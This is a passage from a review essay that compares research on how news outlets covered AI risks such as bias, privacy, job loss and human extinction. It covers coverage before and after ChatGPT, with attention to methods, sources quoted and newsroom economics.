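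The right denominator depends on the question. All AI news is a sensible base for measuring how often readers come across the idea of extinction, ideally with more weight given to widely read stories. To find out which dangers reporters emphasise when they write about danger, the base should be risk news. Neither share can test the distraction hypothesis. If stories about extinction rose from 50 to 150 in a year while stories about bias rose from 300 to 600, extinction's share of the two would grow even though no stories about bias had been pushed out.

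The numerator can also mislead, because counting mentions gives the same weight to a columnist's joke about the Terminator as to a magazine cover story on the end of humanity.

Published research has the same problem. Nguyen and Hekman's chart of risks puts biased data at 56 percent, but the chart covers only articles that mention one of four risks. Biased data came up in 931 of their 3,098 articles, or 30 percent. In Brantner and Saurwein's sample, 79 articles mentioned a loss of human autonomy or control, which is 17 percent of the articles that mention a risk but less than 7 percent of all the articles.

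### Mostly good news

Before ChatGPT, most researchers found that press coverage of AI was favorable. Fast and Horvitz collected every *New York Times* paragraph from 1986 to mid-2016 that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. Both kinds became much more common after 2009.

Chuan and colleagues found a more even balance of benefits and risks in a sample of 399 articles from five American newspapers, published between January 2009 and September 2018. About 53 percent mentioned a benefit and 48 percent mentioned a risk, while more than a quarter mentioned neither. Business was the most common main topic, as it was in the Reuters Institute's study of British coverage.

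The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one team measured attitude and the other measured mentions of risk. A positive article about a new product may still mention job losses. The Austrian study measured both and found that 39 percent of the articles named a risk, but only 17 percent were negative in tone and 44 percent were positive.

Shaojing Sun and colleagues studied AI coverage in four American and British newspapers from 1977 to 2019. According to Brantner and Saurwein's review, they too found that newspapers presented AI as beneficial more often than as risky, and that coverage rose sharply in the last five years of the period.

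Researchers disagree about how the tone changed. Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology sites *Wired* and *Gizmodo* became more critical from January 2010 to May 2021. The two newspapers were slightly more negative than the technology sites. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, studied the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1985 to 2020 and concluded that coverage was more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and more utopian afterwards.

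Part of this disagreement may come from the dates. Coverage could have been more optimistic after 2000 than before and still have become more pessimistic during the 2010s. But Cools and colleagues also contradict Fast and Horvitz, who found more optimism than pessimism in the *New York Times* from the 1980s onwards. Both results are open to doubt. The workers who rated articles for Fast and Horvitz agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic. Cools and colleagues don't report checking whether a second reader would have chosen the same frames, and they included news about automation in general, so their finding about the early years is the weaker of the two.

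### What each team looked for

Fast and Horvitz took their list of concerns partly from a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, which Horvitz co-chaired. Their coders looked for loss of control, job loss, military uses, machines without ethics, slow progress in the field, and harm from merging with machines or from a "singularity" in which machines replace or kill people. The list had no category for biased decisions or privacy. Nguyen and Hekman read 180 articles before building word lists for four "data risks": biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. They had no category for loss of control or extinction.

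The press appears to have worried mostly about runaway machines and unemployment in the first study, and about racist algorithms and facial recognition in the second, largely because of the codebooks the studies used.

*Contending Frames*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: AI Competition, Killer Robots, Economic Gold Rush and World Without Work. AI Competition was the most common. The four frames did not include bias or privacy.

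The table shows how many articles each team found for the risks that matter most to the dispute, where it published a number.

| Study | Corpus | Biased decisions | Privacy or surveillance | Job loss | Loss of control or threat to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | *New York Times*, 1986–2016 | No category | No category | Share of AI articles rose sharply | 231 mentions; share of AI articles more than tripled |
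| Chuan and colleagues | 399 articles, 2009–2018 | Category, no number in the text | Among the most common risks | Among the most common risks | Category, no number in the text |
| Brantner and Saurwein | 1,176 articles, 1991–2018 | 37 | 41 | 101 | 79 |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles, 2010–2021 | 931 | 756 | No risk category | No category |
| Cools and colleagues | 1,039 articles, 1985–2020 | No separate category | No separate category | Mixed with loss of control | Mixed with job loss |

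Present harms were a large part of the news by the late 2010s. In Nguyen and Hekman's corpus, articles about governing AI grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and 69 percent of the articles in that group mentioned biased data. Chuan and colleagues found that ethics came up in 8 percent of articles in 2017 and 27 percent in 2018. They also noticed that most of these articles raised ethical questions in general terms, often in the opening or closing paragraph, and did not pursue them.

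Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, searched a news database for terms such as "artificial intelligence" near words such as "ethics" and got 903 results from 2013 to 2018. After they removed duplicates, broadcast transcripts and off-topic articles, 254 remained, 129 of them from 2018. Prejudice was the most common issue, in 57 articles, followed by privacy in 55, transparency in 45 and job loss in 39. The researchers rated 173 articles balanced or neutral, 55 critical and 26 enthusiastic, and concluded that the coverage was realistic and practical but shallow.

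Their data can also be used to test a prediction from the research on causes of death, that stories about everyday harms would mostly suggest personal precautions. The most common recommendations in these articles were to develop ethical guidelines (28) and to hold a public debate (27). Thirty-one recommendations favoured regulation or slower deployment, and five opposed regulation. Very few recommendations addressed the specific harm being discussed, and only three concerned ways of dealing with bias, the most common issue.

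This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because journalists who use the word "ethics" are likely to be interested in policy already, and an article on how to spot a deepfake might never use it. For the same reason, Ouchchy and colleagues can't tell us how common bias was as a topic in AI news as a whole, or how it compared with extinction. They had a category for control of AI but published no count for it.

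### Loss of control

Fast and Horvitz provide the best evidence that loss of control was a growing theme. The share of AI articles that raised it more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. They also trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit comments about AI. The comments showed a similar trend from 2010 to 2015, so the rise was probably not limited to one newspaper.

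It started from a low level, however. The workers found 231 mentions in 30 years, about 3 percent of the paragraphs that Fast and Horvitz collected. The study also ends in 2016, so it covers the first reactions to *Superintelligence* and to Hawking's and Musk's warnings, but almost none of the years when "Machine Bias" and similar investigations had their effect.

More of the Austrian articles mentioned loss of control than mentioned either privacy or bias, which is evidence against the view that the press ignored loss of control before ChatGPT. But more than half of the articles were about robots, where the question of who is in charge comes up easily. The category was also broad. "Loss of human autonomy, sovereignty, and control" could include a driver who relies too much on a navigation system as well as a machine that takes over the world.

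Chuan and colleagues had a narrower category, threats to human existence, but they show its frequency only in a chart. Of their 399 articles, 34 had "threat" as the main topic and 25 had ethics. They do not say what they counted as a threat, so some of the 34 may have been about weapons or hackers. The coders' ratings of how specifically each article discussed a risk are more informative. Job loss, privacy and misuse scored higher than threats to human existence, which fits the lack of victims and records in stories about extinction.

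Two of the ten frames that Cools and colleagues used are poor evidence of doomsday coverage, because they include stories about job losses. The darkest of the ten, "Frankenstein monster", covers AI as a threat to humankind, but their example is a machine that takes over jobs, and they found the frame most often in articles about work. A milder frame, "Kasparov syndrome", named after the chess champion who lost to a computer, covers the fear that machines will overrule people. Its example is job losses in a parcel department.

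*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, has a similar difficulty. The two most common frames it found were "social progress" and one that combined Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster and runaway science, yet most of the stories were positive about AI. A writer can mention Frankenstein in the introduction and still praise the product in the rest of the story.

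None of these teams published how many articles mentioned human extinction. They also didn't record whether articles that mentioned a machine takeover endorsed the idea, quoted a critic or mocked it, so their figures can't show whether coverage of extinction suffered from false balance or from the scorn Hashim describes.

Most of these studies also ignored timing. Their tables list job loss beside privacy, as if both were present harms, but many stories about AI and employment in those years were forecasts. Crépel and colleagues came closer to separating present from future in a computer analysis published in 2021. According to Nguyen and Hekman, the team found that critical coverage centred on undesirable futures and on regulation in the present. If that is right, the press before ChatGPT was already more interested in the future than a list of risks such as bias, privacy and jobs suggests.

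The counts come mostly from serious newspapers. The *New York Times* supplied everything in Fast and Horvitz's corpus and 59 percent of the articles from which Chuan and colleagues drew their sample, and it was one of only two newspapers that Cools and colleagues read. In the newspapers studied, the most frequently counted risks were usually technical shortcomings, job loss, privacy and bias. Loss of control was a smaller theme that had grown since the 1980s. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* notes that most people get their news from free websites. Popular websites and tabloids may have emphasized quite different risks.

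## Counting AI risk in the news since ChatGPT

The first counts of AI news after ChatGPT's release include popular websites and tabloids, which most earlier studies left out. In these counts, coverage grew several times over and became more alarmed. Extinction is harder to pick out because most teams again grouped it with something else.

### Headlines and warnings in early 2023

In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) analysed 671 headlines published between 1 January and 30 May 2023 by British news outlets, including the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Star*, the *Times* and the *Guardian*. Each headline had to mention AI, ChatGPT or a similar system. There were 38 in January and 195 in May.

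The two researchers read the headlines and sorted them into themes. The largest was "Impending Danger", with 248 headlines, or 37 percent. Another 26 percent explained what a product was or did, 13 percent described something useful AI could do, and 11 percent were about its "negative capabilities". The rest were mostly jokes, reporters' experiments with chatbots, and headlines that fitted no theme.

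The 37 percent of headlines under "Impending Danger" covered different kinds of danger. One said AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk, another mentioned Musk's warning of "annihilation", and a third quoted the head of OpenAI on "significant harm". Roe and Perkins do not say how many headlines dealt with each danger, so their figure does not confirm Weiss-Blatt's view that doomsday stories had flooded the media in 2023. Extinction featured in at most about 37 percent of all the headlines studied, and probably far fewer.

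The themes are more informative about timing. Roe and Perkins used "negative capabilities" for headlines about failures that had already happened, such as ChatGPT's false statement that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery. Only 77 headlines fit this theme, and headlines about future dangers outnumbered them by more than three to one. Even when British newspapers wrote about jobs, they focused on what might happen later.

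Roe and Perkins consider some of the danger headlines sensational, partly because they did not think imminent destruction was an accurate assessment of the risk. That judgement is about AI as well as journalism. Musk did give the warning, and a reader who shares the worry would not think a headline reporting it was exaggerated.

They found no clear political pattern either. "Impending Danger" accounted for 47 percent of headlines in the *Times*, 34 percent in the *Telegraph* and 29 percent in the *Daily Mail*, all of which lean right. In the left-leaning *Guardian*, it accounted for 32 percent.

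Roe and Perkins stopped collecting headlines on 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Their sample therefore covers the March letter calling for a pause but almost none of the reaction to the statement, which makes it less useful for assessing Weiss-Blatt's mid-2023 complaint.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund compared news coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They excluded sites that require a subscription. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true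 increase could be somewhat smaller.

The researchers then ran software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the role of each participant. If a sentence says that artists warn against AI-generated images, for example, the software labels it "Warning" and marks the artists as the speakers. The team picked out the labels related to danger. The share of articles containing at least one rose from 37.7 percent before ChatGPT to 44.8 percent afterwards, and the "Warning" label's share of all labels tripled.

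A sentence about danger may present AI as the threat or as protection against it, so two people also read 400 of these sentences. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28 percent of the later sentences by one reader's count and 30.5 percent by the other's.

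Mentions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, grew in step with AI news overall. Ryazanov and colleagues found 15 articles that mentioned AGI before ChatGPT and 100 afterwards, about 1.9 percent of the total in both periods. A regular visitor to these sites would still have come across AGI nearly seven times as often. AGI is only a rough stand-in for existential risk, because a reporter can cover it as a company's business goal, or write about extinction without using the term.

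Specific abuses helped drive the rise in alarm while the total amount of AI news grew more than sixfold. This is some evidence against the prediction that extinction stories would displace stories about present harms. The data do not cover June 2023, after the extinction statement.

### Extinction's share of the bad news

The best available estimate of news coverage of extinction risk comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for 41 AI-related terms in English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. After restricting the results to national news outlets with a rating for political leaning, they managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o classified 16,312 of these as reporting negative effects of AI and summarised each effect.

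Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest into the categories they had settled on. An article could fall into more than one category.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, election misinformation, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, bias, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
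| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 7.2 percent of the articles about harms and 2.8 percent of all AI articles.

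Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but this understates its prominence because some of the categories above it are very broad. "Societal" combines unemployment, elections, financial markets and the news business. Among narrower subjects, privacy came up in 13.6 percent of the articles and discrimination in 13.0 percent, each a little less than twice the share for existential risk. Economic risks came up in 25.3 percent, more than three times the share for existential risk.

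The researchers also dropped six categories from the ranking, half of the original set, because GPT-4o missed too many examples of them. These included governance and technical failures. GPT-4o recognised at least 70 percent of the examples in each remaining category, but it also misclassified many summaries, so the 7.2 percent could easily be off by a percentage point or two.

Regional differences were modest. Existential risk's share was about 9 percent in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America, and lowest in Africa. Allaham and colleagues write in their discussion that existential risk ranked fourth in Europe, but in their figures it ranked fifth there too, behind content safety at 11.5 percent.

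Allaham and colleagues conclude that news coverage focused more on tangible, present risks than on superintelligence. Superintelligence did receive less attention, but it is less certain that the other risks were present ones, since the "societal" category includes forecasts of job losses.

### Left, right and the meaning of a category

In the 27-country data, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles about harms and 6.8 percent of left-leaning outlets' articles about harms. In Oceania the right-leaning figure reached 23.1 percent, but the sample included very few right-leaning outlets from that region.

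The same three researchers looked more closely at politics in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Their 12,385 articles about harms came from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and again dated from January 2022 to October 2024. This time they took their seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines many earlier lists of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms came up in 37.3 percent of the American articles and malicious use in 31.1 percent.

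Of the seven categories, extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures & limitations", which accounted for 20.0 percent of the American articles. That category also includes chatbots that give unreliable answers, so the figure doesn't measure doomsday coverage alone.

American outlets' stories in this category differed by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets focused on catastrophe, including the possibility that AI would "annihilate" humankind, while left-leaning ones wrote about weak performance, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails". Two articles could therefore count as the same kind of risk even if one portrayed AI as too powerful and the other as not good enough.

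Coverage of present harms also differed by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of the right-leaning articles and 24.9 percent of the left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets often complained about bias against conservatives, or about images from Google's Gemini that showed America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage programs that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition program matched her to a suspect.

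These comparisons need some caution. Right-leaning outlets supplied only 5.8 percent of the 7,893 American articles, or roughly 460, so a few websites that published often could have shaped the result. Allaham and colleagues were also able to download fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified in the six countries, partly because of paywalls, so their results describe free news better than paywalled outlets such as the *New York Times*.

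### Caution in the leading newspapers

The evidence on paywalled newspapers is mostly about tone. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

Ninety percent of the articles focused on the present. Benefits dominated in 46 percent and costs in 37 percent. The most common complaint, made in 53 percent, was that AI did not work very well. A quarter raised bias, marginalisation or inequality. Only five articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity.

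Vicsek and colleagues also noticed, as earlier counts had not, that the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and that articles using them tended to criticise them as unrealistic and a source of hype. Hashim complained about this attitude in 2024, but the finding comes from a small sample of three newspapers, and Hashim was writing about a period when AI had become much more capable.

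The team tracked the volume of coverage up to 2024. The three newspapers published little about AI before 2016, more each year until 2019, less for the next few years, and then far more in 2023. AI news as a whole has therefore peaked more than once. Downs's issue-attention cycle allows for this but does not help to date the peaks.

In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the summer after the extinction statement. They found that reporters treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain. They call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology and journalists take part in the story they tell.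 All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

Those comparisons show that existential fears had reached serious newspapers in three countries, but not how often reporters wrote about them. Magalhães objects less to the fear than to the sense of inevitability, which he thinks served the interests of large technology companies. In his view, newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist the way companies develop and introduce AI.

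A 2025 study by Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues compared frames and sentiment in AI news from 12 countries. Piper and Pearman report that it found North American news more negative than news from other regions. North American journalists may be unusually worried about AI, or they may be negative about most things. Piper and Pearman set out to distinguish between these explanations.

### Is it AI, or is it North American news?

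Piper and Pearman published *The Many Morals of AI* in October 2026, but it covers only news articles from 1 January 2022 to 9 September 2024. They searched 12 English-language newspapers and news sites from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and got 48,201 results. A language model listed each article's three main topics, and they kept the 8,924 articles with AI among those topics. They then drew 4,000 of the rejected articles for comparison, 1,000 from each region.

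Next, they asked two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, to state each story's moral in one sentence and then give a few keywords for it. The researchers chose the wording of their questions at random from eight versions. A moral counted as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, among them "risk", "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "trust". People who checked a sample found most of the keywords at least moderately relevant 96 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Gemini.

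North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those from the other regions. An estimated 33.1 percent of them were negative, compared with 12.8 to 14.7 percent elsewhere. But North American articles on other subjects, used for comparison, were negative even more often, at 40.8 percent.

The researchers then compared AI articles with the same sentiment. Among these, the North American lead in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. Negative sentiment is thus associated with about two-thirds of the gap but does not explain the rest.

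Piper and Pearman take this as a sign that caution about AI is largely part of a broader habit of negative storytelling. That interpretation may overstate the role of habit. A story about a hiring program that rejects qualified women is negative because of what the program did, so adjusting for sentiment removes some of the concern about AI along with any general gloom. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that this kind of data cannot establish causes.

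The sentiment measure also has a problem. The published questions ask the models how a story represents AI, even though the comparison articles are mainly about something else, so the 40.8 percent may partly reflect passing remarks about AI. If so, it is an imperfect guide to how negative North American newspapers are in general. The other regions are not a neutral standard, since one of the two Chinese newspapers is the state-run *China Daily*, which has its own reasons to cover technology favorably.

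The study's 15.1-point figure also cannot show which kind of risk worried North American journalists more, because an article about unfair lending and an article about the end of humanity can both have a cautionary moral.

### Counts that reach into 2025

Few researchers have covered the period after 2024, and most of those who did studied something other than existential risk. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. The monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In 2026 the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes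 took up a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and others declined.

A declining share does not necessarily mean fewer reports, and the OECD acknowledges that the news covers only some incidents. Its monitor is useful for tracking shifts among present harms but poorly suited to measuring coverage of extinction risk, which appears in the news mainly as warnings and forecasts.

The media-analysis company Carma examined 12,000 articles published by 500 outlets in 2025. According to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, 57 percent of the coverage was positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, analyses the sentiment, themes and framing of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025.

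Two smaller sources suggest how prominent extinction is when researchers derive their categories from the articles. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), identifies eight frames in 300 articles from the same three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues used. The frames include misuse and misinformation, work and automation, and environmental impact. None is specifically about extinction, though one may include it. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies six narratives in English and Spanish news, one of which is "AI versus human". That label could cover stories about either a machine takeover or an illustrator losing work to an image generator.

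### Why the numbers disagree

| Study | Material | Main result | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | 671 British headlines, January–May 2023 | 37% about impending danger | Mixed with job loss and other dangers |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from free websites, May 2022–May 2023 | Articles with danger language rose from 37.7% to 44.8% | No count; AGI in about 1.9% of articles |
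| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles about harms, January 2022–October 2024 | Societal risks in 50.6% | 7.2% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles about harms, January 2022–October 2024 | Priorities differed by country and politics | Mixed with technical failures |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles from three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | Benefits dominated in 46%, costs in 37% | A few articles |
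| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles, January 2022–September 2024 | North American lead in cautionary morals of 15.1 points, or 5.0 after adjustment | Mixed with all other cautionary morals |

Some of these results appear to conflict only because their denominators differ. Carma's 57 percent is a share of all AI coverage, while the 7.2 percent for existential risk is a share of articles that report harms. Most AI news can be positive even as the negative coverage becomes more frightening.

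The period matters just as much. Roe and Perkins studied five months in which the pause letter and a run of new products made AI a major story. The 27-country figure is an average over 34 months, which could hide a short burst of alarm. The sample has about 480 articles about harms per month. If June 2023 had 1,000, and 300 mentioned extinction, that month's share would be 30 percent, and the other months would need to average just under 6 percent to produce the published result.

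AI coverage also varied by outlet. Readers of right-leaning American websites were more likely to see human extinction mentioned than readers of left-leaning ones, and a *Wall Street Journal* subscriber in 2021 would have read mostly about useful products. Weiss-Blatt and Hashim may simply have been reading different outlets.

Prominence is the hardest of these to correct for, because most counts give a cover story and a passing mention equal weight. Roe and Perkins come closest to measuring it because they studied headlines, and more people see a headline than read the article. But they did not record where a headline appeared or how many people saw it.

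### Did extinction ever dominate AI news?

Extinction did not dominate AI news in any period that researchers have measured. Between January 2022 and October 2024, it appeared in about 3 percent of AI articles and 7 percent of articles about harms, and bias and privacy each appeared more often. In early 2023, 37 percent of British headlines about AI fell into a category that combined extinction with job losses and every other impending danger.

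Extinction risk may still have dominated for a few days or weeks, or on front pages. This is most likely to have happened in the summer of 2023, the period with the least evidence. Two of the studies ended within a day of the extinction statement, and those that continued into 2024 give no monthly figures for extinction. Weiss-Blatt's description of mid-2023 could therefore be right about the most visible stories, but it does not fit AI coverage as a whole.

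Like the older counts, the newer ones don't seem to record whether articles about extinction endorsed the warnings or mocked them, so they can't be used to test Hashim's complaint or the prediction of false balance. Anthis and colleagues mention one scheme that at least separates existential risk from immediate societal risks and from a "balanced" account of both. Researchers could settle much of the argument between the two camps by applying it to a few hundred articles a month.

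The most recent news has been counted least. The latest published figure for existential risk appears to end in October 2024, and no count of any kind of AI risk seems to cover 2026. Simon's data on AI and climate coverage run to June 2026, but they record only whether a story mentioned AI. From July 2026 onwards, even mentions of AI are uncounted, including those in the wave of extinction stories in September and the reports on Christiano's lectures in November.

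## Sources, newsroom routines and funders

Article counts show which risks reached readers, but not why editors chose those stories. Singer and Endreny thought that changes in how the news defines a hazard usually begin with reporters' sources. Researchers have since counted the people quoted in AI news and interviewed some of the reporters who quote them. Funding records also matter because foundations and AI companies now pay for some journalism.

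### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources and universities 17 percent. Industry sources outnumbered government sources six to one. Musk appeared in 12 percent of the articles.

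The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) describes the study's 33 percent figure as a share of articles. But the researchers counted individual sources, so the share of articles that quoted someone from industry could well be higher.

The Musk figure is easy to overinterpret because he also ran companies that reporters covered, and the 12 percent does not separate articles about his warnings from articles about his cars. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* cited the figure in 2023 while arguing that hype and panic come from the same prominent people.

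The same three researchers and Anne Schulz then searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts*). The 16 percent with industry ties received 65 percent of the news mentions but only 18 percent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 never appeared. Twelve people accounted for 64 percent of the mentions, and of these, nine had strong industry ties and two were philosophers.

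This does not prove that working for a technology company gets an academic into the news. As Brennen and colleagues point out, companies have been hiring prominent researchers, so these academics may have been well known before they were hired.

Industry voices were still prominent after ChatGPT, at least in the *New York Times*. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations, a sector that includes many campaigners on bias and surveillance. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called industry insiders "AI experts", while one article attributed worries about jobs, disinformation and elections to "civil society groups and academics"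 without naming any. Barakat does not say how many articles were in the sample, so it is hard to judge how reliable the percentages are.

In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers quoted, 30 percent came from business and 30 percent from science. They conclude that their results do not support the fear that industry leads the debate.

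That conclusion depends on what "industry-led" means. Business had nearly the same share of sources in Germany as in the British study, and the main difference is that scientists had a much larger share in Germany. The argument that British coverage was industry-led also relied on what the articles were about, which Lüders and colleagues did not measure. When they classified the experts by type of knowledge, people who build AI systems made up about 41 percent, and people with scientific knowledge of how the systems work only about 20 percent. They call for caution about this last result because their two coders did not agree often enough on how to classify the experts.

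In the German data, the people quoted most often until March 2023 were users of the technology and others it affected. In April, just after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, developers rose to 35 percent of speakers and people who offered ethical judgements to 18 percent, while users fell to 15 percent. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter may have caused this shift, which did not last. If so, a warning about AI led journalists to give more space to the people who make it.

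Source counts record who spoke but not which danger they raised, which makes the counts much less useful for studying the dispute over near-term and long-term risk. An executive may be in an article to promote a product, to play down a risk or to warn of extinction, which some critics think is another way of promoting the product. The counts do suggest that people harmed by AI systems, and the groups that speak for them, are missing from coverage. These people and groups rarely have a press office that emails reporters every day.

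### What each kind of story costs

Reporters needed to do very little to cover the extinction statement of May 2023, because the Center for AI Safety had already written the sentence and collected the signatures. A reporter could confirm the signatures, call a critic and file the story. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *2023* says the news first appeared in the *New York Times*, under a headline about industry leaders warning of a "risk of extinction". Such a headline is accurate if the leaders gave that warning, whatever AI turns out to do.

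Other outlets can then produce their own versions with even less work. British technology journalists told Brennen and colleagues in 2019 that they look to competitors and press releases for topics and sources. One tabloid reporter said that rewriting information somebody else had gathered was "basically bridging the line with stealing". Another journalist admitted that once reporters find someone who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". A new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. These habits help explain why a few famous people give so many of the warnings readers see.

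Some of the journalists, who worked at tabloids and online outlets, also had to meet traffic targets. Weiss-Blatt's article for Freethink collects evidence that alarming stories attract traffic. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* said that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had attracted five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared.

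These are individual successes that their writers chose to mention, and they compare frightening stories with cheerful ones or with the rest of the day's news. They do not show whether stories about extinction attract more readers than stories about deepfakes. Weiss-Blatt's other example, a *New York Times* columnist's story about his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, concerned the behaviour of a product people could already use. Microsoft's technology chief called the story one of the most-read in the paper's history.

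Reporters can have reasons besides traffic to prefer bad news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". A reporter who believes this has a professional reason to look for danger, but not to favor either near-term or long-term risks.

An investigation into a present harm takes much more work. The reporter has to discover that a court or welfare office uses an algorithm, request its records, and wait while officials decide what to release. Somebody must analyse the data and check the analysis. The reporter also has to find people the system harmed, persuade them to talk, and give the agency and the vendor a chance to respond. Any of these steps can fail after months of work, and the newsroom may have nothing to publish.

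Grants from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds reporting on neglected subjects, give some idea of what AI accountability reporting costs. When the Center launched its AI Accountability Fellowships in 2022, it offered each journalist up to $20,000 over eight months for expenses such as records requests, travel and data analysis, Talking Biz News reported. The fellowships now last ten months, and the maximum has risen to $25,000, according to a call for applications that Opportunities for Africans posted in 2026. Fellows also need a news organisation willing to publish their work.

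In return, the newsroom gets a story that others can check and a particular official or company can act on. The Pulitzer Center says that reporting by its first 27 fellows triggered policy reforms and official inquiries, but it is a funder describing its own success and does not say how many investigations changed nothing. Still, a warning of extinction offers no comparable prospect of official action, because no agency can fix the problem by withdrawing a faulty program.

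How long a story takes to report does not always depend on whether it concerns present harms or existential risk. A celebrity deepfake is quick to report. An investigation into whether an AI company follows its own safety policy may take as long as one into a sentencing program, even though the policy concerns future catastrophes. The Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI, told potential donors in 2025 that even technology desks with a strong interest in AI tend to put model releases and funding deals ahead of longer-term trends. It listed technical research findings and Chinese policy among the subjects that get less coverage as a result. On another fundraising page, Tarbell estimated that there were only a few dozen full-time AI reporters and said that in-depth investigations were "falling by the wayside".

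An organisation raising money for AI journalism has an interest in saying that there is too little of it, but the British journalists had described similar shortages of time and money six years earlier. Brennen also said in the Oxford Internet Institute's 2018 press release that AI coverage was developing as news organisations cut specialist reporting, including on science and technology.

Newsroom routines therefore favour product launches most, followed by dangers that take the form of an event. Existential risk gets more coverage under these routines when somebody famous speaks about it, and less the rest of the time. Hashim and Weiss-Blatt could both be describing the effects of the same routines, because a subject that enters the news only through dramatic statements will seem overexposed in some weeks and neglected in others.

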